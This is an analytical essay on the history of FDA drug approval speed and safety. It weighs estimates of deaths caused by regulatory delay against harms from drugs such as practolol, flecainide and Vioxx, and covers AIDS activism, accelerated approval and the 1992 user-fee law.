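Practolol, the drug in Wardell's estimate, turned out to be dangerous. Wright (1975), in *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, described 27 patients whose eyes had become dry and scarred. Three of them lost most of their sight. Some patients also had rashes, damaged hearing or inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. Britain withdrew the drug in December 1975. Mann (2007), in *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction*, reviewed the 201 reported cases of abdominal scarring and found that it had begun, on average, about four years after the patient started taking practolol, and in one case more than eleven years after.

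Wardell knew about these injuries when he wrote, and considered the risk small and acceptable for heart attack patients. He may have been right. Gieringer lists about 1,000 injury claims in Britain over six years, around 100 of them severe, compared with the 10,000 lives a year that could supposedly have been saved in the United States. The trade-off looks much worse for people with mild high blood pressure, who had other drugs to choose from. Because the abdominal injuries had a four-year latency, a trial lasting a year or two would have missed most of them, and an American release in 1970 would have exposed patients for years before anybody knew. The FDA had held the drug back because of concerns about tumours, so it protected Americans from practolol's other harms largely by luck.

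The injuries don't invalidate the estimate of lives saved, because timolol and propranolol also reduced deaths, but the results of those trials weren't reported until 1981 and after. Anyone who counts deaths from 1974 or 1977 has to assume either that Americans would have taken practolol or that doctors would have been right to guess that other beta-blockers worked just as well.

### Encainide and flecainide

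Such guesses are sometimes badly wrong. Wardell complained in 1979 that the FDA had approved only two drugs for heart rhythm disorders between 1962 and 1975, although these disorders are a common cause of death in heart patients. It was natural to expect that approving more of these drugs would reduce deaths.

The United States later got two more heart drugs, flecainide in 1986 and encainide in 1987. Both suppressed irregular heartbeats, and doctors hoped that this would prevent sudden deaths. They relied on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), heart attack survivors then took either one of these drugs or a placebo, and more of those on the drugs died. Sales dropped by 75% after the investigators disclosed the result in April 1989.

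Nobody could have spotted those deaths without a trial. Heart attack survivors often die suddenly, so a death caused by flecainide looks like any other. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide* compared sales of the drugs with national death rates from coronary disease between 1982 and 1991. The rates fell in a straight line throughout, with no bump while doctors were prescribing the drugs or dip when they stopped. The extra deaths may have been too few to show up in national figures. Deaths from wrongful approvals, like deaths from delay, can therefore go unnoticed.

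### Estimates for other drugs

Kazman proposed that every time the FDA approves an important drug, someone should publish the number of people who died during the review. His example was misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers cause. These ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, the drug was 94% effective at preventing them, and the review took nine and a half months, so he estimated that the delay caused 8,000 to 15,000 deaths. This assumes that the drug would reduce deaths by the same proportion as ulcers, and a similar assumption failed with flecainide. Kazman also counted the whole review as avoidable, which assumes that officials could have learned nothing from it. He admitted that the figure was inexact. When he put the idea to the FDA's commissioner in 1989, the commissioner agreed that such a calculation was possible but preferred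 that others do it.

Gieringer tried to estimate the deaths caused by delay across all drugs. He and the medical experts he consulted estimated that new drugs had lowered the US death rate by 50 to 102 deaths per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, mostly through better control of blood pressure and strokes. That is a fall of roughly 2 to 4 per 100,000 each year, so if every drug had arrived a year later, the death rate in any given year would have been higher by that amount. In a country of about 200 million people, this comes to 37,000 to 76,000 additional deaths per decade. After adjusting for reviews of 8 to 19 months and leaving tuberculosis out of the low estimate, he arrived at 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade.

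Most of the improvement came from drugs that the FDA had approved before 1962, when by Gieringer's own account its delays were fairly short. His range is therefore a careful estimate of how many people would die because of a delay if medicine kept improving at that pace, not of how many the post-1962 rules had killed. He summarized it as tens of thousands of lives per decade. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* restates this as a loss "in the hundreds of thousands", which his figures support only towards the top of the range, when added up over the more than two decades since the law.

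Gieringer estimated that American strictness avoided 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade, counting disabling injuries as well as deaths. Even his lowest estimate of deaths from delay is about twice the upper end of that range. But CAST is a reason to distrust his estimate of the benefit, because he based it on drug disasters that people had noticed.

### Do regulators fear the wrong deaths?

Critics argue that FDA officials err towards delay because they are blamed for approving bad drugs but not for the deaths that delay causes. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, said that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticized approvals were too frequent to count. "The message to FDA staff could not be clearer," he concluded. Kazman used this testimony to support the critics' argument.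 Tabarrok, who blames the slow approval of beta-blockers for "probably tens of thousands of deaths", adds that the caution did little to improve safety. He cites a comparison showing that about 3% of approved drugs later came off the market for safety reasons in the United States and Spain, and about 4% in Britain.

The arthritis drug Oraflex fits the theory well. The FDA approved it quickly, partly on foreign data, and critics demanded stricter rules in 1982 after reports linked it to 11 American deaths. Even the lowest estimate of deaths attributed to the beta-blocker delay is far higher.

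Officials probably faced more pressure to avoid approving a harmful drug than to approve a useful one quickly, but the people who died waiting soon got attention too. Congress held hearings on the drug lag in 1979, only a few years after Schmidt's remark, and the FDA responded with a faster track for important drugs. The FDA commissioner at the time responded to the "100,000 Killed" editorial in a published letter. Kazman was still quoting Schmidt around 1990, after Congress had held the kind of hearings that Schmidt said it never held.

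FDA Commissioner Donald Kennedy defended the agency in a 1978 medical journal article, "A Calm Look at 'Drug Lag'". He argued that many patients would take beta-blockers for years, so the FDA was right to demand long-term animal studies first. He added that some of the drugs now looked like potential causes of tumours, and that the FDA had spared Americans "a potentially dangerous kind of exposure". Wardell answered that the agency was taking credit for protecting people from the only drugs then proven to prevent deaths after a heart attack.

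Kennedy had a point that even a small cancer risk matters when millions of people take a drug for decades. But that risk is a weaker reason to withhold the drug from someone who has just had a heart attack and has a one in ten chance of dying within the year. The FDA could have allowed trials in those patients while the mouse studies continued.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported in *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) that approval took 20 months on average, of which the FDA accounted for 17 and the companies for 3. The auditors agreed with the critics that this kept useful drugs from patients and that some foreign countries were faster. In four of the five countries compared, approval took 6 to 18 months less. This lag is much shorter than the seven or ten years in the beta-blocker estimates because the auditors measured only the time officials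 spent on finished applications. They also found that important drugs took almost as long as minor ones. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration's Efforts to Speed Up the Drug Review Process* listed vague guidelines about what an application should contain among the causes of delay. Clearer guidelines would have saved time without lowering the standard of proof.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains the agency's caution differently in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the FDA's influence rests on its reputation with doctors, companies, Congress and patients. An approval that goes wrong damages that reputation and is hard to take back, so officials have a reason to wait, but a delay that angers organized patients damages it too. On this account, caution does more than protect the agency, because doctors who trust its judgement are readier to prescribe what it approves.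 Gieringer similarly conceded that a delay may increase confidence in a new drug and so help it reach more patients once it is on sale. He added that this does not excuse delays caused by sheer inefficiency, and vague guidelines cause delays of that kind.

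## AIDS patients and earlier access to unproven drugs

Researchers calculated the deaths blamed on the late approval of beta-blockers only afterwards, but people with AIDS in the 1980s knew at the time that they were waiting for drugs and that most of them would die first. In October 1988 they protested at the FDA's headquarters, and over the next four years they won much of what they wanted. By 1994 some of the same activists were asking the agency not to approve a drug so quickly.

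### What the protesters wanted

About 45,000 Americans had died of AIDS by then. People lived for about three years after diagnosis on average, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). Testing a new drug took eight to ten years, according to *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*, published in The Nation that winter. The only approved drug against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, was AZT (zidovudine). It could cost $800 a month, and many patients couldn't tolerate it.

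More than 1,000 people surrounded the building in Rockville, Maryland. The best-known group among them was the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), founded the year before. Peter Staley, a former bond trader with AIDS, climbed the front of the building to hang a banner. Others lay down under cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". Police arrested nearly 175 people.

ACT UP wanted the FDA to approve drugs faster once they had proved safe and looked likely to help, but it did not ask the agency to stop requiring proof that drugs work. It also wanted insurance cover for experimental treatments and trials that admitted women and drug users. It asked researchers to compare each new drug with an existing treatment or another experimental one instead of a placebo. In *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989), ACT UP also demanded that people with AIDS and their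 advocates have full votes on every body that chose which drugs to test, designed the trials or advised the FDA on AIDS treatments.

Edgar and Rothman (1990), in *New Rules for New Drugs*, point out that earlier critics such as Wardell and Peltzman argued from costs and benefits and mostly accepted that experts should decide, while AIDS activists claimed a right to choose for themselves. By the 1980s American patients could refuse any treatment, but officials still decided whether they could try a new one. Edgar and Rothman thought the activists' claim left open the hard question of how anyone would find out whether a drug works if everybody can take it before it is tested.

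In an early dispute over placebos, ACT UP argued that people with a fatal disease would avoid placebo trials, or would join and secretly take other drugs, which would spoil the results. The FDA replied that placebos were the fastest way to get an answer. The first AZT trial supports the FDA on speed. Over 24 weeks, 19 of the 137 patients on placebo died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT (Geffen and Low, 2017, *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*). But the activists also objected to placebo trials because of deaths like those 19.

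### Early access and votes on committees

The FDA had begun to loosen its rules before the protest. In May 1987 it let companies sell drugs that were still in trials to patients with serious or life-threatening diseases. Another rule followed within days of the protest, about three weeks before George Bush was elected president. WETA presents this rule as a response to the protest. The Nation traced it to a deregulation task force that Bush chaired, and said it formalized the fast procedure the FDA had already used for AZT. The protest probably sped up a change that was already under way.

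The activists had a stronger claim to credit for the "parallel track", which supplied experimental drugs during trials to patients who could not join them. Its first big test came in September 1989 with ddI, a drug similar to AZT. David Kessler, then the FDA's commissioner, says in his *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994) that 26,000 people received ddI this way. The manufacturer collected safety data on nearly 8,000 of them.

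In April 1991 the company applied for approval with results from early trials in 170 adults and 98 children, which would normally have been far too little. The FDA took the unusual step of examining data from a larger trial that was still running, comparing patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Patients who switched from AZT to ddI had gained about 15 cells per cubic millimetre after eight weeks, while the counts of those who stayed on AZT kept falling. The agency approved ddI that October, on condition that the company finish its trials. In April 1992 the larger trial showed that the drug helped patients, and it also led the FDA to recommend a lower, safer dose.

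In December 1992 the FDA turned this improvised procedure into a rule called accelerated approval. A company could sell a drug for a serious disease after showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company then had to run a confirming trial, and the FDA could withdraw the drug if the trial failed or the company didn't run it. The rule gives patients earlier access while still testing whether the drug helps them, provided that the company runs the confirming trial.

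Patients also got votes on whether to approve drugs. Mark Harrington of ACT UP was the community representative when an FDA committee considered ddC, another drug of the same kind, in April 1992. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (Harrington, 2001), he recalls seeing no evidence that it was safe or effective. Activists argued about it at length the night before the vote. He concluded that his job was to represent them, so he voted for ddC in combination with AZT but against its use alone. By his account, the manufacturer, Roche, never ran the follow-up studies it had promised, and a government-funded trial later found the combination no better than AZT alone in patients who had already taken AZT.

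His vote shows a difficulty with giving affected people a say, because someone has to speak for them. Harrington came to think that the activists at these meetings were unusually well informed and keen on new drugs. Most people with HIV had much less access to medical care, and many did not want to take a toxic, expensive drug without knowing whether it worked.

### The Concorde trial

If AZT helped people who were already ill, it might also help infected people who did not yet have symptoms. *Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) tested this in 1,749 symptom-free people in Britain, Ireland and France. Half started AZT immediately. The other half took a placebo and switched to AZT when they developed symptoms or, after a 1989 rule change, when their CD4 counts stayed low and their doctor thought it was time. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. The typical participant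 was followed for just over three years.

| | AZT at once | AZT deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 877 | 872 |
| Share of time before illness spent on AZT | 81% | 16% |
| Typical change in CD4 count after three months | +20 | −9 |
| AIDS or death within three years | 18% | 18% |
| Alive after three years | 92% | 94% |

The small difference in survival could easily have been due to chance. The difference in CD4 counts was almost certainly real, and it lasted for up to three years, but it didn't help patients live longer. *Concorde* therefore warned against uncritical use of CD4 counts as a surrogate, which the FDA had relied on for ddI. Activists later showed the agency an analysis of 16 trials of such drugs, in which changes in CD4 counts predicted the effect on patients about as well as chance.

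Concorde's result applies to AZT taken alone, not to early treatment in general. The virus soon becomes resistant to AZT when it is the only drug, so people who started early had often used up the benefit before they needed it. Combinations of drugs can suppress the virus indefinitely, and in 2015 a large trial called START established that people should begin them as soon as they are diagnosed. Nobody could have learned from CD4 counts that the advice to treat early was wrong for AZT alone, or that it was right for the combinations that replaced it.

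### Why some activists opposed quick approval of saquinavir

Harrington, Staley and others had by then formed the Treatment Action Group (TAG). In 1994 Roche was preparing to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs called protease inhibitors. Its main evidence was a 24-week trial of 302 people, fewer than 100 of whom took the most promising three-drug combination. In June TAG and three other AIDS organizations wrote to Kessler asking him not to invite the application yet.

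The letter, published by the Treatment Action Group (1994), gave several reasons. Too few people had taken saquinavir for long enough to show that it was safe. Nobody knew whether CD4 counts indicated that this class of drug helped patients, and Roche's planned follow-up trials were too small to show whether saquinavir did. Roche had also broken its promises about ddC. Once saquinavir was on the market, researchers might feel ethically bound to test each later protease inhibitor against it, and if the two did equally well, it could be because neither worked.

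TAG proposed a large, simple trial of saquinavir, which Time reported would involve 18,000 people and take two to five years. Patients would take one of two doses of the drug or a placebo, along with whatever approved HIV drugs they and their doctors chose. The sickest patients would have a separate programme. Some of the people who had protested six years earlier were now asking for a placebo trial. This wasn't a simple reversal, because everyone in the trial could still take the standard treatment.

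Other activists were furious. According to POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, more than 50 organizations united to defend accelerated approval, and Roche rejected the 18,000-person trial. The company did double one of its own trials from 1,500 people to about 3,000. Harrington admits that TAG should have consulted more widely before sending the letter. Kessler described the choice as one between "access and answers", and he saw that access could get in the way of answers, because patients who can already get a drug are less willing to join a trial that randomly assigns who receives it.

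The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995 for use in combination with older drugs. By then TAG supported approval too, because large trials were under way and Roche had opened an early access programme. Two stronger protease inhibitors, ritonavir and indinavir, followed within months. In a trial that TAG helped design, ritonavir halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS.

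Harrington argues that the delay helped patients. Only about 4% of each dose of saquinavir reached the bloodstream, and he thinks that if people had taken it a year earlier, thousands would have developed resistant virus that the better drugs could not control. That is plausible, but he was defending his own campaign. A later trial found that even saquinavir prolonged life in advanced patients when they took it with an older drug, so with earlier access, some people who died in 1995 might have lived long enough to get ritonavir. Nobody has shown which group was larger. TAG's case for better trials is stronger than its case for a later approval, and the ritonavir trial suggests that getting good evidence didn't have to take years.

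### Accelerated approval since the 1990s

Cancer drugs now account for most accelerated approvals. A 2024 analysis by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff in the medical journal *JAMA* followed 46 cancer uses approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43%. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to full approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still awaiting a decision.

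Some of the trials for the 57% were unfinished, and others measured something else, such as how long a tumour took to start growing again, so these drugs were not necessarily useless. But the FDA gave full approval to at least nine uses without proof that patients lived longer or better. Early approval of the drugs that did work gave patients the benefit years sooner. Whether early approval was worthwhile depends on how large those benefits were and how much the other patients lost in side effects, money and time, neither of which a success rate measures.

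The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is the best-known case of a surrogate that divided the experts. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. A later analysis found signs in one trial, but not the other, that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that the favourable trial was not good enough evidence, and the eleventh was undecided. The agency approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, and three advisers resigned. The agency relied on the fall in amyloid as a surrogate and gave Biogen about nine years to confirm a benefit.

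The Alzheimer's Association, the largest American charity for the disease, had campaigned for aducanumab's approval, so this was another case of organized patients asking for faster access. But Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for the drug only in trials, and few people took it. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it produced a result. A related drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a trial of about 1,800 people, so amyloid may be a better surrogate than the critics thought. Patients still don't know whether aducanumab worked.

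Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now insist that a confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it can withdraw a drug more quickly if the trial fails. TAG had asked for the first change in 1994. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency said "under way" would generally mean the trial had started enrolling patients and had a realistic completion date. Makary's single-trial default is separate, because accelerated approval concerns what trials have to measure, not how many a company needs.

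The FDA still finds it hard to refuse a drug that desperate families want. In 2023 it gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease in boys, because the treatment made their muscles produce a shortened form of a missing protein. The trial meant to confirm the benefit missed its main goal, but in 2024 the agency widened the approval to include patients who could no longer walk. Two teenagers in that group died of liver failure in 2025. The FDA then had the company pause shipments and later restricted the treatment to patients who can walk.

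### Can a dying person decide alone?

Some patients' advocates think that someone who is going to die anyway and understands the risk shouldn't need a committee's agreement to take an unproven drug. Abigail Burroughs, a student with cancer, died in 2001 at 21 after failing to get an experimental drug. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA, claiming that terminally ill adults with no approved options have a constitutional right to buy drugs that have passed the first phase of trials.

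A three-judge federal appeals panel sided with the Abigail Alliance in 2006, by two votes to one. The full court reversed the decision the next year in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*, by eight to two. Under American law, an unwritten right counts as fundamental only if it is deeply rooted in the nation's history. The Alliance argued that, until the 1962 law, Americans had been free to judge for themselves whether a drug worked. The majority replied that governments had regulated drug safety for much longer, and that a first-phase trial in a few dozen people doesn't establish safety. It also rejected comparisons with self-defence. Without a fundamental right at stake, the government needed only a rational reason for the restriction, and protecting patients from unsafe drugs was one. The judges added that Congress was free to change the rules.

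The ruling settles the legal question more than the moral one. The two dissenting judges thought the case was about a person's right to try to save her own life, which has a much longer history. The odds also matter, because on the FDA's typical figures only about one in ten drugs that pass the first phase of trials also pass the other two. A dying patient may reasonably accept those odds, though she can also lose some of the time she has left.

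In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets people with life-threatening diseases take a drug after its first-phase trial without the FDA's permission, if they have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. The company still has to agree to supply the drug. The FDA had rarely been the obstacle. The GAO found in 2017 that the agency had allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 requests for unapproved drugs over four years. Montana has gone further by opening such treatments to people who aren't dying, so the argument that patients have little to lose doesn't apply to them. In 2025 the state created a licence for clinics that offer these treatments, with support from people who hope to slow ageing.

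Early access can also harm other patients by weakening the evidence from trials. Grossman, in *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution*, writes that the deepest split among the activists was over whether it is acceptable to limit a dying person's freedom in order to learn which drugs work. Early access doesn't always ruin the evidence, since the ddI trial reached an answer even though thousands of people were taking the drug outside it. But early access needs rules that protect the trial, and one patient deciding alone has no reason to supply them. Gregg Gonsalves, who signed the 1994 letter, argues in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that groups now citing ACT UP to argue for further deregulation of the FDA have misunderstood it.

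The AIDS case is good evidence that a public body can, within a few years, give the people harmed by delay a real part in the decision. It is weaker support for acting on a forecast of what those people want. Someone who asked the crowd in Rockville in 1988 could have correctly predicted that they would welcome faster approval. It would have been much harder to predict that Staley, who hung the banner, would ask for a larger trial six years later, or that most of the movement would be angry with him for it.

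## Review deadlines after 1992 and the effects of faster approval

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. The agency spent the money on more reviewers and agreed to meet deadlines. Within a few years the average review took about half as long, though companies still had to supply much the same evidence. The law is probably the best available test of what happens when a regulator makes decisions faster but keeps the power to approve or reject.

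### What the law changed

For the two decades before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the FDA had no effective time limit on its reviews. The act gave it six months to review "priority" drugs, which promise a real advance over existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest. Congress cut the twelve-month limit to ten in 1997. The agency had to meet the deadline for nine applications in ten. It could still reject a drug or ask for more data, but if it kept missing its targets, it risked losing the user fees. By 2006, those fees made up 42.5% of the budget of the FDA's drug centre, according to the National Academies.

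Drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 spent an average of 31 months under review, and those approved from 1996 to 2001 averaged less than 17, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

Earlier estimates of the harm from delay required much guesswork. Peltzman had to imagine drugs that nobody had developed, and Wardell had to compare two countries with different doctors and companies. After 1992, researchers could compare the same agency at different times, using existing drugs and the agency's own recorded dates.

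The FDA got more staff and tighter deadlines at the same time, so it's hard to separate their effects. Accelerated approval also became a formal rule in December 1992, and the 1997 law confirmed that one trial plus supporting evidence could sometimes be enough for approval. But most drugs went through the ordinary procedure, where the biggest change was how long the FDA took.

### What the faster reviews were worth

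*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) is the fullest attempt to add up the results. Reviews were already getting slightly shorter before 1992, so the economists couldn't credit the law with the whole improvement. In 2005, some of the same economists had compared approval times with that earlier trend and concluded that the law made approvals considerably faster than the trend alone would have.

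They then used each drug's American sales to estimate what it was worth to patients and to its maker, and how much of that value came from having it sooner. Like Peltzman, they measured the patients' benefit as consumer surplus. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies had submitted under the first two versions of the law and later withdrew for safety reasons.

| Effect of the law | Estimate |
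|---|---|
| Extra profit for drug companies | $7–11 billion |
| Extra benefit to consumers | $7–20 billion |
| Total benefit | $14–31 billion |
| The same total, expressed in life-years | 140,000–310,000 |
| Life-years lost to drugs later withdrawn | At most about 56,000 |

The range for consumers is wide because nobody knows exactly how much of a drug's value its maker captures through the price while the patent lasts.

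Even the lowest gain is two and a half times the highest loss, which makes the law look like a clear success, but the two figures measure different things. The gain of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years is the total benefit in dollars divided by $100,000, the value the economists assigned to a year of life, and not a count of patients who lived longer.

The total also includes the companies' profits. Profits benefit somebody and may pay for more research, but it seems odd to count them as years of life and weigh them against patients' deaths. The consumers' share alone is 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. These figures value a life-year at $100,000. At $300,000, which the economists also considered, the total gain falls to between 47,000 and 103,000 life-years, and the low end is below the 56,000 lost.

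Philipson and colleagues call their figure for the loss "an extreme upper bound". It assumes that the law was to blame for every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody, and both assumptions inflate the loss. However, the injury count comes from reports that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA, and most side effects are never reported. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir put the typical unreported share at about 94%. The estimate also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. It is therefore an upper bound only on the law's share of the blame, since the harm itself could be larger than the figure used.

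### Side effects after quicker reviews

In *The risk we bear* (2008), Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, studied 310 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001. She counted 96,751 serious reactions reported in each drug's first two years on sale, including 17,797 deaths. She tested whether drugs with shorter reviews had more reports, after allowing for how many people took each drug, how old and how ill they were, how novel the drug was, and whether it had already been sold abroad.

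According to AHRQ, a review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths. After Olson accounted for review speed, whether a company had paid a fee made little difference. This is evidence against the suspicion that the fees themselves made the FDA more lenient.

Her estimate implies that there would have been roughly 1,800 fewer reported deaths if every review in her sample had taken ten months longer. The true number would be nearer 30,000 if fatal reactions went unreported as often as other side effects, although doctors are presumably more likely to report deaths. It could also be lower than 1,800, because a report only means that somebody suspected the drug, and many of these patients had cancer or AIDS and might have died anyway.

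Olson's result is consistent with the claim that patients gained overall, because she measured only the risks and says they have to be weighed against the benefits. But her study is evidence that the old, slow reviews were not entirely wasted time, contrary to what Kazman assumed in his misoprostol estimate.

Researchers disagree about whether the overall safety record got worse. Berndt and his colleagues (2005) found that the FDA's faster pace had not changed the share of new drugs that companies later withdrew. Wolfe (2014), a doctor and longtime critic of the agency, reported on a study that found more withdrawals and new "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, among drugs approved after 1992. The periods are hard to compare because drug monitoring also improved, so some of the additional warnings may reflect problems that nobody would have noticed earlier.

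### Approvals just before the deadline

To avoid this problem, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that all faced deadlines, rather than drugs from before and after 1992. If hurrying causes mistakes, the drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline should have more safety problems than the others.

They published their results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. The FDA checked the data, found mistakes and challenged the conclusion. Carpenter admitted that the team had left out "four or five" black box warnings, but replied that the FDA's own records were missing some too. He released the raw data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures:

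| Drugs with a severe safety problem after approval | Approved just before the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected study | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. About two dozen drugs had problems altogether. If the 88 drugs had done as well as the rest, about nine fewer would have had problems over 13 years, though nine drugs can still hurt many people if one of them is widely used.

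*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), a later study with more data, showed how strongly the deadlines affected the FDA's behaviour. Priority drugs still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. The likelihood then dropped sharply. For ordinary drugs, the same kind of jump came in the twelfth month until 1997, then in the tenth after Congress moved the deadline. There was no such pattern before 1992.

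The odds of a new black box warning were about three times as high for drugs approved in the two-month rush, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were about seven times as high. Some of this difference could have arisen even if nobody hurried, because difficult applications take longest, and drugs with unsettled safety questions would therefore tend to be decided near the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching each late approval with similar drugs approved at other times, and the link mostly remained. They acknowledge that matching can't remove every hidden difference between the drugs.

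Researchers suspect that deadlines do harm at the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they were rushing to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. Officials have a reason to finish on time even if the label needs more work, because a late decision is embarrassing immediately and a badly worded warning may not cause trouble for years. This is the opposite of the bias that critics such as Kazman describe.

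Carpenter and colleagues estimate that each safety withdrawal is associated with 29,741 additional reports of deaths. This figure deserves less trust than their others because Olson counted only 17,797 such reports for all 310 of her drugs combined, though over just two years per drug. Carpenter and colleagues offer their estimate only as a suggestion that withdrawals reflect real harm.

Janet Woodcock, then in charge of drugs at the FDA, rejected the idea that deadlines forced bad approvals. "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," she told reporters, and she pointed out that the agency could always refuse approval. The agency does have that legal power, but the same CTV News report lists four drugs, the best known being the painkiller Vioxx, that the FDA approved just before the deadline and that later had to come off the market.

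### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999, mainly for arthritis. It was meant to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, had been studying the records of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider. Of these patients, 26,748 had taken Vioxx. He found that high doses roughly tripled the risk of heart attacks and sudden cardiac death. The extra risk at ordinary doses was smaller and less certain. Senator Chuck Grassley accused the FDA of having "silenced" Graham in the weeks before Vioxx was withdrawn, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*.

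That November Graham told the Senate that as many as 139,000 Americans might have suffered serious side effects from Vioxx, and that 30% to 40% of them had probably died. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that he based this on the risks in Merck's own trials. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, the study published by Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), estimated 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease. At the national average fatality rate of 44%, Vioxx would have killed between 39,000 and 62,000 people.

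Graham estimated these deaths by applying a risk ratio from trials to everyone who had used the drug, much as Wardell had done with beta-blockers. A senior FDA official objected that the deaths existed only in a mathematical model. The main trial compared Vioxx with another painkiller, naproxen, so if naproxen protects the heart, Vioxx would look more dangerous than it was. Anyone who accepts the estimate of 100,000 deaths from the beta-blocker delay can't consistently dismiss Graham's number for being an extrapolation, and the same applies in reverse.

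Philipson and colleagues used voluntary reports to put the deaths from Vioxx at 1,349, and assumed that each death meant 16.2 lost years of life. If Graham's estimate replaces their death count, Vioxx alone caused the loss of about 630,000 to a million life-years, at least twice the highest estimate of what the law had gained.

The FDA might well have approved Vioxx even without the law, so the harm from Vioxx doesn't show that the law did more harm than good. Faster review would have to be responsible for between a seventh and a half of that harm to cancel out the law's whole gain.

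Merck applied for approval of Vioxx in November 1998, and the FDA approved it six months later. At the average pace of the early 1990s, the decision would have come around June 2001. By then reviewers would have seen the results of a trial in about 8,000 patients, published in November 2000, in which people on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as people on naproxen. The trial had started before the approval, so reviewers would probably have had these results even if the drug had not yet been on sale.

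The FDA might not have refused Vioxx even then, since it left the drug on the market after seeing the trial and added a warning to the label in April 2002. But starting sales 25 months later would have cut the time Vioxx was on sale by about two-fifths. If the harm was spread evenly over that time, avoiding two-fifths of it would have been worth most or all of the benefit from faster reviews. This is close to a worst case, because important drugs tended to get quicker reviews even before 1992, Graham's estimate may be too high, and Vioxx spared some patients a bleeding ulcer. Still, the law's overall effect on life and health is much less certain than the published figures suggest, and one widely used drug could determine whether it is positive.

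Vioxx stayed on sale for almost four years after the trial came out, nearly three-quarters of its time on the market. The FDA would have prevented more harm by approving the drug just as quickly and acting on the trial than by returning to its old pace of review.

The agency was badly equipped to do that. At first it could not spend the fees on monitoring side effects, a restriction that the consumer group Public Citizen criticised. Yet the number of new drugs rose from 28 in 1995 to 53 in 1996. The National Academies later found that the drug centre's growth had gone largely into shortening reviews. Congress had provided far less money for detecting wrong decisions than for making decisions faster.

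### Which country approves new drugs first?

The drug lag that Wardell described has mostly reversed. In *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, Olson (2013) found that more new drugs were launching first in the United States, and that the rest were arriving there sooner after their launch abroad. Downing and colleagues, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, found that the United States had been first to approve about 64% of the drugs that both American and European regulators had approved over the previous decade. By the FDA's count, 34 of the 50 new drugs it approved in 2024 had not yet been approved anywhere else.

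Being first isn't purely a matter of a regulator's speed. America is the most profitable market for medicines, so companies often apply there first.

A country that approves a drug first also gives up the chance to learn from its use elsewhere. While Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide in the United States, other countries discovered its harms. Olson found a similar but smaller advantage among drugs approved from 1990 to 2004. Drugs that had been sold abroad for longer before reaching the United States caused fewer problems for American patients. Slower countries are therefore safer partly because patients in faster ones took the drugs first, and not every country can wait for another to go first.

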